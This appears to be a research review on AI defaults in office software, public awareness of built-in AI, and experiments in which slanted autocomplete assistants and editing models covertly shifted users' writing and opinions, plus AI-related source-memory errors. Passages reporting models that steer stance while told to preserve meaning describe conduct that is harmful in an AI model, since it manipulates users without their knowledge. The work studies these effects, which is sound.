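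Even a forced choice shows only what people want at that moment. Among those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, about a third kept it when they next had to choose, and many said it was better than they had expected. A vendor can fairly argue that some people will discover they like an AI feature only if it is already on. But an increase in use doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. Allcott and colleagues estimated that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

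Asking people what they want can also mislead, because they may not know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people who regularly handle work email 15 pairs of invented email scenarios each and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much each had influenced them. On average they ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. Effort was the best predictor.

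Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants ranked the two almost equally. A rule that weighted the four factors by participants' own rankings also predicted choices only modestly worse than one that weighted them by behaviour (57.7% against 61.3%), although giving all four equal weight did slightly better than using the rankings. The emails were hypothetical. The study is a reason to be careful with a survey in which 80% of staff say they want AI for urgent messages, but not to ignore what staff say.

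### Keeping the feature and keeping the words

People often confuse two kinds of default in an email program, the setting that leaves the drafting feature on and the wording of the draft. Once a finished draft is in the reply box, sending it as it stands is easier than changing it.

A full draft is closer to a default than grey suggested text is, because whatever the writer doesn't change goes out under her name. Grey text is only the quickest way to finish a sentence. A writer who ignores it keeps her own sentence, so strictly speaking it isn't a default.

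The pension plan had the same two layers. Automatic enrolment put people in the plan, and the 3% rate determined how much they contributed. An employee could be glad to be saving and still be stuck at a rate she would never have picked. Similarly, someone might read the help pages and decide to switch on AI drafting, but at the end of the day still send a supplier a draft that says "I completely understand your concerns" when she doesn't understand them.

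Inattention explains why people leave the setting on better than it explains why they keep a draft's wording. They can go for years without seeing a checkbox, but a draft is right in front of them. Ease and endorsement are probably stronger reasons for keeping the wording, since the draft saves typing and may look like what a competent colleague would write. If Lai and colleagues are right that people want help mainly with emails that take effort, they will tend to ask for drafts in the cases where rewriting one takes the most effort.

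A company that counts how many people turn the feature off therefore learns nothing about the wording. It would have to look at how often people edit drafts before sending them, and even then, the sender may have been happy with an unedited draft.

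## How many people know that their everyday software contains AI?

Between about a third and two-thirds of people don't recognise AI in software they use, depending on how pollsters ask. Most of the evidence is about phones, social media and household apps, and very little is about email, documents or spreadsheets. The evidence is therefore only a rough guide to how many people leave an AI feature on in office software because they don't know it exists.

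### Asking in general, then showing a list

The most widely quoted figures come from comparing answers to two questions. Pollsters ask people in general terms whether they use AI, and also ask which products or features on a list they use. They count anyone who picks something from the list as an AI user, and treat the gap between the two results as the share of people who use AI without knowing it.

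Gallup (2025), working with the nonprofit Telescope, surveyed 3,975 US adults online in late 2024. 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps and streaming services among the six.

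News organisations contradicted each other about this result. Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, wrote that 64% didn't realise they were using AI, and Axios similarly wrote "nearly two-thirds". Tech Brew (2025) wrote that 64% reported having used such products. According to Gallup's own release, 36% said they had used them and the other 64% did not say so, so Tech Brew's version is wrong.

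Brookings wrote that only 36% "realize that these products use AI". The answers don't show that, because someone who had used ChatGPT that week could truthfully say yes without knowing that her maps app uses AI.

Samsung, which sells phones with AI features, commissioned a similar survey of 2,000 US adults from Talker Research. In *AI is Already Revolutionizing the Mobile Phone Experience* (2026), Samsung announced that 90% of Americans use AI on their phones but only 38% realise it. In the survey, 51% said they didn't think they used AI on their phones. When shown a list of features, 86% of respondents reported using common AI tools daily, though Samsung's version gives the figure as 84%.

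Neither company makes clear whether the 86% refers to everyone or only to the people who had said no. This makes little difference to the main finding, because even if it refers to everyone, at least seven in ten of those who denied using AI must then have picked something from the list. But Samsung had a commercial reason to want this result. In its announcement, Samsung tells readers who doubt they need an AI phone that they are probably using AI features already.

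The method is older than the current generation of AI. *New Research Reveals Deep Confusion About Artificial Intelligence* (GlobeNewswire, 2017) describes a 2017 survey of 6,000 people in six countries by Pegasystems, a business software company.

| Survey | Sample | Said they used AI | Used something on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasystems, 2017 | 6,000 people in six countries | 34% | 84% |
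| Gallup, 2025 | 3,975 US adults | 36% | 99% |
| Samsung, 2026 | 2,000 US adults | 38% | 90% |

The three questions covered different things (any experience of AI, the past week, and phones), so the similar percentages in the third column may be a coincidence.

### What the gap measures

The gap includes several kinds of people who aren't clearly unaware, such as those who are unsure whether they have used AI. CRM Buyer's *AI Confusion Widespread Among Consumers* reports that, in response to the Pegasystems question, 34% said they had interacted with AI, 34% said they never had, and 32% didn't know. Counting everyone who didn't say yes as unaware would give a figure nearly twice the share who said they had never interacted with AI.

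Others may have forgotten what they used, since a general question leaves people to remember it without the reminders that a list gives. Pollsters would probably find a similar but smaller gap if they asked people whether they had used "any medicine" this week and then read out painkillers, antacids and eye drops.

The pollster's choice of products also affects the result, because with a long enough list almost everyone counts as an AI user. An earlier Gallup survey, reported by MIT Technology Review, counted 85% of Americans as users of AI because they used navigation, streaming or ride-sharing apps. The later survey, which listed six products, reached 99%. The surveys are from different years, so the longer list won't account for all of the increase.

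The most serious objection is that people may disagree with the pollster about what AI is. Samsung's list included weather alerts, autocorrect and automatic screen brightness. Someone may know that her phone brightens the screen when a sensor detects sunlight, but say she doesn't use AI because she doesn't count that as AI. If the phone follows a fixed rule, she is right under the European Commission's definition.

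Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", as quoted by Tech Brew. People could easily disagree about whether a weather app fits that definition. The definition also doesn't match what people now think of as AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI they thought of. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 3% named search engines and 1% named writing and editing.

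So a headline such as "64% don't know they use AI" groups together people who don't know, are unsure, have forgotten, or disagree about what "AI" means, and the two-question method can't distinguish between them.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

The results of Pew's older test are harder to explain as disagreement over what counts as AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes six multiple-choice questions that 11,004 US adults answered in December 2022. Each question had four options and a "not sure". For health products, the right answer was a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and the wrong ones were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. Even someone with a very narrow idea of AI could work out which option came closest.

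Only 30% answered all six questions correctly, and the average score was 3.7. People did best on the fitness tracker question (68%) and worst on the only question about email, where 51% correctly answered that sorting messages into spam uses AI. Some of that 51% may have guessed. If everyone who didn't know had guessed at random among the four options, about 35% would have known the answer and another 16% would have guessed correctly. Since people could also choose "not sure", the share who knew is probably somewhere between 35% and 51%.

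Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% answered every quiz question correctly, compared with 14% of those who had not studied beyond high school. An office full of graduates might therefore score higher on the quiz than the national figures suggest.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the largest recent study outside the US. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, asking whether they had used social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition, and whether each of these uses AI. On average, 36% didn't know that a given technology uses AI. For social media, which 90% used, the figure was 47%.

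Asking product by product avoids the problem with Gallup's 36%, since knowing about ChatGPT doesn't help anyone answer a question about social media. But all three products use AI, so a person who said yes to everything would look perfectly informed. Pew guards against this by including wrong options. The researchers gave their definition of AI only after these questions, so people answered using their own definitions.

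In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, awareness barely changed. The share of people who didn't know that social media platforms use AI was 44% then and 46% two years later. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, so using AI on purpose evidently did little to help people recognise it elsewhere.

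### Asking what the software does

Researchers can avoid the argument about what counts as AI by leaving the term out of their questions. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users about the news feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's home page. Facebook's software chose which posts to show. To find out whether people knew this, the researchers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed.

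Twenty-five of the 40 people (62.5%) were unaware of the filtering and expected Sarah's post to be there. They thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. Their belief about what the software did was false, however AI is defined.

Eslami and colleagues then showed participants their friends' posts with the hidden ones marked. People who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and often angry, especially when it had hidden posts from close friends and family. Some had blamed their friends for the silence. The anger mostly faded. Two to six months later, most people were about as satisfied with the feed as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

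The sample was small and came mostly from around one university town in Illinois, so the 62.5% figure can't be generalized to all Facebook users, let alone to office workers a decade later. The study is more valuable for showing how people discovered the filter. Most of the 15 who knew about it had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others. A worker who reads only the summary of an email thread has no similar comparison to make.

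A researcher could ask the same kind of question about office software, such as how the last four hundred cells in a user's spreadsheet got their values, and whether the method could get one row wrong and the next one right. The user's answer would show what she understood about the feature, whether or not she called it AI.

### Silence in app reviews

Kraishan looked for signs of awareness in app reviews rather than surveying users, searching 1.48 million American reviews for 74 terms such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply". The headline figure is that 11.9% of reviews mentioned AI, although 47.4% of the apps had AI features. But the 11.9% includes reviews of apps without AI features. The share was 23.7% for apps with AI features and 0.8% for the others.

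The other three-quarters of the reviews of AI apps don't mention AI, and Kraishan infers that users rarely recognise or articulate it. But users can recognise AI without mentioning it. Reviews of these apps averaged 52 words, and people tend to write about crashes, prices and whether the app does its job. The sample also included chatbots. Someone who reviews a chatbot with the words "love it, so helpful" surely knows that it is AI, but the keyword search would count her review among those that don't mention it.

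A comparison with features that everyone knows about would help. If only 5% of map app reviews mentioned satellite positioning, for example, then 23.7% for AI would look high. Without such a baseline, the reviews show how often people mention AI but little about how many know it is there. Mentions rose from 8.3% to 14.7% of reviews over the year or so of the study, but that could reflect new features or more publicity as easily as better recognition. Kraishan proposes interviews and diary studies to find out why many reviewers don't mention AI.

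### What is known about generative features

Surveys about weather apps and spam filters may be a poor guide to software that writes text. The closest to a direct result comes from one question in the 2026 Pew survey, in which Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Six in ten said yes, three in ten said no, and one in ten weren't sure.

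More people reported reading these built-in summaries than using chatbots (49%), which suggests that many people recognise a generative feature they never asked for. Search summaries are easy to recognise, though, because they sit at the top of the page and usually carry a label. Grey text that finishes a sentence and automatically filled spreadsheet columns have no label. Fewer people probably know that those features use AI, but Pew didn't ask about them. Pew also couldn't check whether any of the 30% who said they hadn't read a search summary had read one without realising what it was.

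Press coverage exaggerated what the Pew survey showed about awareness. The Next Web (2026) reported that many people used smartwatches and smart speakers "without identifying them as AI tools", but Pew had asked only whether people owned these devices.

There is a figure for how many office workers say they use AI in email, but none for how many people know their email software contains it. Fyxer, which sells an AI email assistant, surveyed 2,000 US office workers in May 2026. According to TechInformed, 30% said they used AI to write emails and 22% said they used it to read them. The survey couldn't count anyone who used AI in email without knowing it.

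Other surveys of generative AI exclude such people by design. For its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), Microsoft screened out workers who answered "never" or "don't know" when asked about using generative AI for work. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes a survey of 1,503 Americans that didn't ask 163 people unfamiliar with generative AI whether they used it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), the researchers told participants to ignore AI overviews in search engines when describing what they used generative AI for. These choices make sense for studying deliberate use, but they exclude the people and features most relevant to this question.

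An employer could get a better answer than any of these surveys by asking staff which features they think are on in their email, documents and spreadsheets, then comparing the answers with their account settings. The list could describe each feature by what it does and include a few that don't exist, to catch people who say yes to everything.

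## Do people notice when AI suggestions change what they write or think?

In most experiments so far, people didn't notice the change. When researchers gave a writing assistant a hidden slant, users' texts and opinions moved towards it, yet most users described its suggestions as balanced. They could all see that an assistant was helping them (awareness of presence), but most seem not to have realised that it was influencing them (awareness of influence).

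### An assistant with a hidden slant

Much of the evidence comes from a research group centred on Cornell University. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant much like Gmail's grey suggested text, except that it made suggestions only when they paused, and they accepted these one word at a time.

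The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. The software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, for about half of the users, or why it is bad, for the rest. In early trials, the model tended to drop its assigned side when a writer argued firmly for the other, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

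A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People who wrote unaided were mildly critical, arguing that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

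Convenience explains part of this. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the average post by 0.29. Among people who finished in under 160 seconds, the shift was 0.38, which suggests that some of them accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still shifted by 0.20. Participants also wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and accepted only 11.5% whole.

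The assistants also shifted people's opinions. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both assistants changed what people wrote (by about half a standard deviation) more than the views they stated afterwards (about a fifth). Presumably, some participants posted arguments they did not fully believe.

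### Who noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked users of the assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said the suggestions weren't, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. More than half of the people who disagreed with the assistant still called its suggestions balanced.

Some participants may have seen a milder slant than the researchers intended. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side, but only 62% of its suggestions did when it finished a sentence the writer had begun. The division into supporters and opponents is also rough, because the researchers asked participants about their prior opinions only afterwards. Even so, suggestions that favor one side most of the time aren't balanced, and few participants objected.

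It is harder to tell how many people misjudged the assistant's influence on them, because an experiment that compares group averages can't identify the people who changed. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. The rest weren't necessarily mistaken. The ten-point difference in the survey could have arisen from only one person in ten changing their answer, in which case most of the people who denied any influence on their opinions would have been right.

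Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested self-knowledge more directly by comparing how much people thought an algorithm had influenced them with how much it actually had. Their 120 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage was moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one that made large random errors. On every trial, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

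The biased algorithm still raised participants' own estimates, from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. On a common scale, the two changes were equally large, but participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

People therefore underestimated the bad influence compared with the good one, perhaps because those who believe an algorithm is wrong assume they have discounted it. The shift was only about two points on a 100-point scale, but in a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, it reached five points and grew with practice. Judging dots is also very different from office writing, but it has a correct answer, unlike a question about social media, so the researchers could measure the error as well as the change.

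### Changing people who accept nothing

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments with 2,582 people in *Science Advances*. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) gives the fullest press account.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote unaided, and some had an AI assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words and that the researchers had programmed to favour testing. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

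According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided group, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure".

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. They chose not to accept its suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided group in other ways, but the most likely difference makes the result more convincing. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing were probably already more sceptical of testing than average, and without the assistant's influence they should have finished further from its position than the unaided group.

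In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so that each person's views could be compared before and after. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In a death penalty essay described by Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change.

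About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Dolan adds that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

### Warnings that didn't work

The second experiment also tested whether a warning would protect people. The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted less than people who received no warning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

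Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been, "and nothing helped". As he describes it, the warning was more pointed than the standard line that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which Science News compares it to. People see such lines constantly, so the failure of one would be unremarkable.

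The failure of the advance warning matters more for everyday software than the failure of the debriefing. A debriefing has to undo a change that has already happened, but people warned in advance could have read every suggestion sceptically. They knew the assistant was present and slanted, yet their views still shifted, so telling users that a feature exists may not be enough to protect them from it. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning has to appear alongside the suggestion.

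The experiment didn't detect an effect from the warnings, but that doesn't show they have none. Williams-Ceci's wording was that the warnings didn't "reliably" reduce the influence.

### How a suggestion might change a mind

Good arguments, the simplest explanation, probably don't fully explain why people's opinions moved. People who read the fixed list of arguments had the same kind of information as people with the assistant, but their opinions moved less. Jakesch and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same thing. If arguments had gradually won people over, their posts should have drifted further towards the assistant's side as they wrote, but the slant was there from the first sentence.

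Participants may also have deferred to the assistant because they saw it as an expert. Most participants in the 2023 study thought it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. However, nothing in participants' comments suggested that they felt obliged to go along with it.

Another explanation is that people come to believe what they write in their own voice. They may infer their opinion from their text, as they might infer someone else's, or change it because a mismatch between what they wrote and what they think is uncomfortable. Suggestions may also keep directing attention to one side's arguments, so those come to mind when people give their opinion in the survey. Or people may mistake ease of writing for agreement. If a sentence in favour of testing is easy to finish and one against it is hard, the favourable view may start to feel like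 the natural one.

Each of these three explanations can account for the list's weaker effect, so the comparison doesn't help to choose between them. The results from people who accepted no suggestions are slightly more informative.

| Explanation | Why a list read beforehand might do less | Why people who accepted nothing might still shift |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in one's own voice | It doesn't supply words for the writer's own sentences | They may have typed similar arguments themselves |
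| Attention to one side | It appears once, while suggestions keep coming | They still saw the suggestions |
| Fluency mistaken for agreement | It doesn't make the next sentence easier to finish | Harder to explain, since they turned down the easy ending |

The attention explanation fits both results with the fewest extra assumptions. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to isolate a mechanism, and that the assistant did lead people to write in more biased ways, so the first explanation remains possible. Neither experiment measured fluency.

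If AI suggestions change people's opinions only when they accept them, a company could estimate that influence by counting accepted suggestions. If reading a suggestion is enough, that count leaves out everyone who reads a suggestion and rejects it.

### Warmer replies

Influence on tone seems to depend more on using the AI's words. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) put 219 pairs of people into text conversations about a policy issue and randomly decided who would have smart replies, like Gmail's, generated by Google's system. People with smart replies sent slightly more positive messages overall, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at what people had typed themselves.

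In a second experiment with 291 pairs, conversations with deliberately negative smart replies were more negative than conversations with positive ones or with Google's. But conversations with Google's smart replies were not significantly more positive than conversations with none. Smart replies therefore make people sound more cheerful when they send the cheerful suggestions, but the evidence that Google's version makes a whole conversation more positive is mixed.

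Smart replies also affected the person receiving them, which was less expected. When one partner used more smart replies, the other typed more positive messages and rated that partner as more cooperative and friendlier. Participants couldn't see which messages were smart replies, and their guesses about how often their partner used them were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22). Those who thought their partner was using a lot of smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative, regardless of how many the partner actually used. Someone who has turned off every AI feature in her own email could presumably still write more positively because a colleague uses smart replies.

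### Christmas and sushi

AI suggestions can be slanted without anyone intending it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o in grey text. The researchers didn't instruct the model to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

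Indian participants mostly kept typing rather than accept these suggestions, yet their writing still became more like American writing. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay which country its author came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written unaided and 83.5% for essays written with suggestions. For the leave emails, which have no festivals or dishes to reveal the author's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where guessing would be right about half the time. Better grammar didn't explain the change. Indian essays about Diwali written unaided mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those written with AI tended to focus on lights, sweets and family gatherings.

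This is partly because the model wrote about half the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays, and essays that share an author will resemble each other. Unlike Hohenstein and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues didn't separate out the words people typed themselves, so they can't show how far the writers' own style changed. They also didn't ask whether anyone noticed. Indian participants altered or deleted suggested text in 63.5% of their tasks, so they clearly found some of it wrong for them, but they may have missed the effect of the suggestions that seemed fine.

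### Edits that strengthen an opinion

A tool that rewrites a finished draft can change its meaning even when told not to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They scored each post's stance before and after the rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software trained on posts that people had labelled by stance.

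The models tended to push posts in consistent directions. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable towards feminism, abortion and every other topic except atheism. Other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. A model's answers when asked for its opinion only moderately predicted how it would edit. For example, the models gave positive answers about atheism but tended to make other people's posts about it more negative.

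University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) announced that the models "consistently changed the direction of posts", but the main analysis covered only changes in how strongly a post expressed its view, as when "might be useful" becomes "let's embrace". It left out any post that had changed sides, on the grounds that a writer would be unlikely to share it. The office worker's proofreader changed her report in much the same way. In both cases the writer recognises the sentence, although it now makes a slightly different claim.

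Small changes could add up if many people use the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which everyone's posts pass through the AI, and each person's opinion is a mixture of her original view and the edited views she reads. In a simple version, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the eventual change in average opinion is the AI's one-off change multiplied by

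(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is how much weight people give their original view, and m is how much of a writer's opinion remains after each edit. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so an edit that moves the average post by 0.05 eventually moves average opinion by about 0.08. In simulations on real social networks where 60% of users adopted the tool, the largest multiplier was 8.9.

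The multiplier depends on assumptions about how people influence each other. The editing results come from texts alone, with no writers involved, so nobody knows how many would have noticed the stronger wording and changed it back.

### Closing a pay gap

Unnoticed influence can also do good. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to assess two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", whose résumés were matched for qualifications. Participants read the résumés, then wrote about each applicant from memory with an AI assistant. Its suggestions for John were always neutral. Its suggestions for Jennifer were neutral, stressed warmth ("friendly and approachable") or stressed competence ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the group.

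In the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, people who received neutral or warm AI suggestions recommended a lower salary for Jennifer than for John. The gap largely disappeared among people who received suggestions about competence, who were also more likely to trust Jennifer to lead a difficult project. Few participants seem to have realised what the suggestions were for. Several praised the assistant and assumed that the researchers were studying how well people work with AI.

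More people in every group still chose John than Jennifer for the job, and the small rise in Jennifer's share wasn't statistically significant. People who received the competence suggestions were also less willing to work with her, which fits earlier research on how people penalise women who seem assertive.

The study's design suggests that the AI influenced participants' ratings through their own notes. When they rated the applicants, they could no longer see the résumés, but the evaluations they had written with the AI's help were at the top of the page. A manager who relies on interview notes that AI helped her write last month is in much the same position. If she thinks of the notes as her own, she has no reason to discount them.

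Calling this a correction is also complicated. The salary gap was unfair, since the applicants were equally qualified, but Liu and colleagues gave the assistant a version of Jennifer's reference letter that emphasised her competence more than the one participants had read. Evaluators were therefore repeating praise based partly on evidence they had never seen. An assistant working from the same résumé as the evaluator might close less of the gap.

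### How far this applies to ordinary software

None of these experiments tested a default-on feature in software people already used. The Cornell researchers slanted their assistants on purpose, and Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. They also picked a topic on which few people have fixed views. Their figures suggest what a biased assistant could do, but are a weaker guide to what Gmail does.

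Commercial tools can have their own slants, however. Tsirtsis and colleagues used instructions published by the social network X to recreate its feature for explaining posts, then applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed only the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Users would have had no reason to know that instruction existed.

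The people in the writing experiments were mostly paid online participants in a single session. They had less reason to care about their text than someone writing to a client, which may have made them easier to influence. But they used the assistant for only minutes, while office workers may see suggestions every day for years. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so the shift might fade by the next morning or build with repetition.

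Participants also knew they had an assistant. Agarwal and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial, and Liu and colleagues required people to call up suggestions at least eight times. It isn't clear whether people who don't know AI is present would be influenced more or less. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, alongside an AI that answered "sad" too often. Exactly half the groups were sad. By the end, people who knew they were working with an AI chose "sad" 61% of the time, compared with 55% for those who thought its answers came from another person. Believing the source was an AI made the answers more persuasive, so failing to recognise one might offer some protection. But the people who were less influenced thought the answers came from another person, whereas a worker who takes grey text for a harmless typing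 aid may not think of it as having a source at all.

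## Can people later say which words and ideas came from the AI?

A week after working with a chatbot, people can usually say whether it wrote a particular sentence, but they are much worse at saying whether it supplied the idea. They do worst when they and the AI each did part of the work, as happens whenever a built-in feature helps someone with her own writing.

Both judgements depend on source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from. The office worker may remember the explanation in her report, that late deliveries caused the dip in sales, but not whether she thought of it herself or took it from a suggestion.

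### How people work out where a thought came from

People infer where a thought came from using the features of the memory, because memory has no label for the source. This is the account given by the source monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and two colleagues published in 1993. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that memories of events people saw or heard tend to include more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the mental effort of imagining them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

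People usually judge quickly where an idea came from. When the useful features of a memory are too faint, they rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. They can also reason more carefully, like someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town. But Johnson and Mitchell note that people tend to reason this carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Few would do so for the wording of an email.

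People are more likely to mistake the source of something when two sources are similar or when they weren't paying much attention. Poor attention damages memory of a source more than recognition of the content, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, so text that merges into one's own document should be hard to trace. When a colleague suggests a phrase, the writer can later remember the colleague's voice and the room they were in, but an AI suggestion appears as grey text in her own typeface, halfway through her sentence, and she accepts it with one key while thinking about what comes next.

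Editing probably makes this worse, because the writer then remembers working on words she didn't compose. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) showed how this happens between people. Students in groups of four took turns inventing new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then wrote down improvements to some of the group's ideas, pictured others, and did nothing with the rest.

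A week later, the students had to list only the ideas they had come up with themselves. They wrongly listed an average of 0.3 ideas from other students that they had done nothing with, 0.5 that they had pictured and 1.4 that they had improved. It made no difference whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's, so personal relevance doesn't explain the result. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea leaves the same traces of mental work as inventing one. In their earlier experiments, the effect persisted despite a cash incentive to avoid it, and it grew with time.

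### The AI Memory Gap

An office worker who asks an AI for an idea and then writes it up is doing much the same as those students. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people in that position would make the same mistake. They gave 184 adults in the UK and the US eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five solutions per problem, each in one to three keywords. Participants then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence.

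Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and everyone worked in all four combinations: with the chatbot for both, for ideas only, for sentences only, and for neither. When they had the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, while without it they had to type.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. The researchers had not warned them about a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed there would be one. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were.

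| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues also report these results as changes in odds, which sound more dramatic. The odds of being right about an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea came from the AI and the participant wrote the sentence than when the participant worked alone throughout. They were 86% lower when the idea came from the participant and the AI wrote the sentence.

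Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. People who worked alone were right 92.4% of the time and wrong 7.6% of the time, so their odds were 92.4 / 7.6, or about 12.2. A 95% fall leaves a twentieth of that:

12.2 × 0.05 = 0.61

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a percentage. Odds of 0.61 give 0.61 / 1.61, or about 38%, which matches the table. Accuracy therefore fell by about 55 percentage points, and anyone who read "95% lower" as a fall in accuracy would badly overestimate the effect. The same calculation for the 86% fall in odds gives odds of 1.7, or about 63% accuracy.

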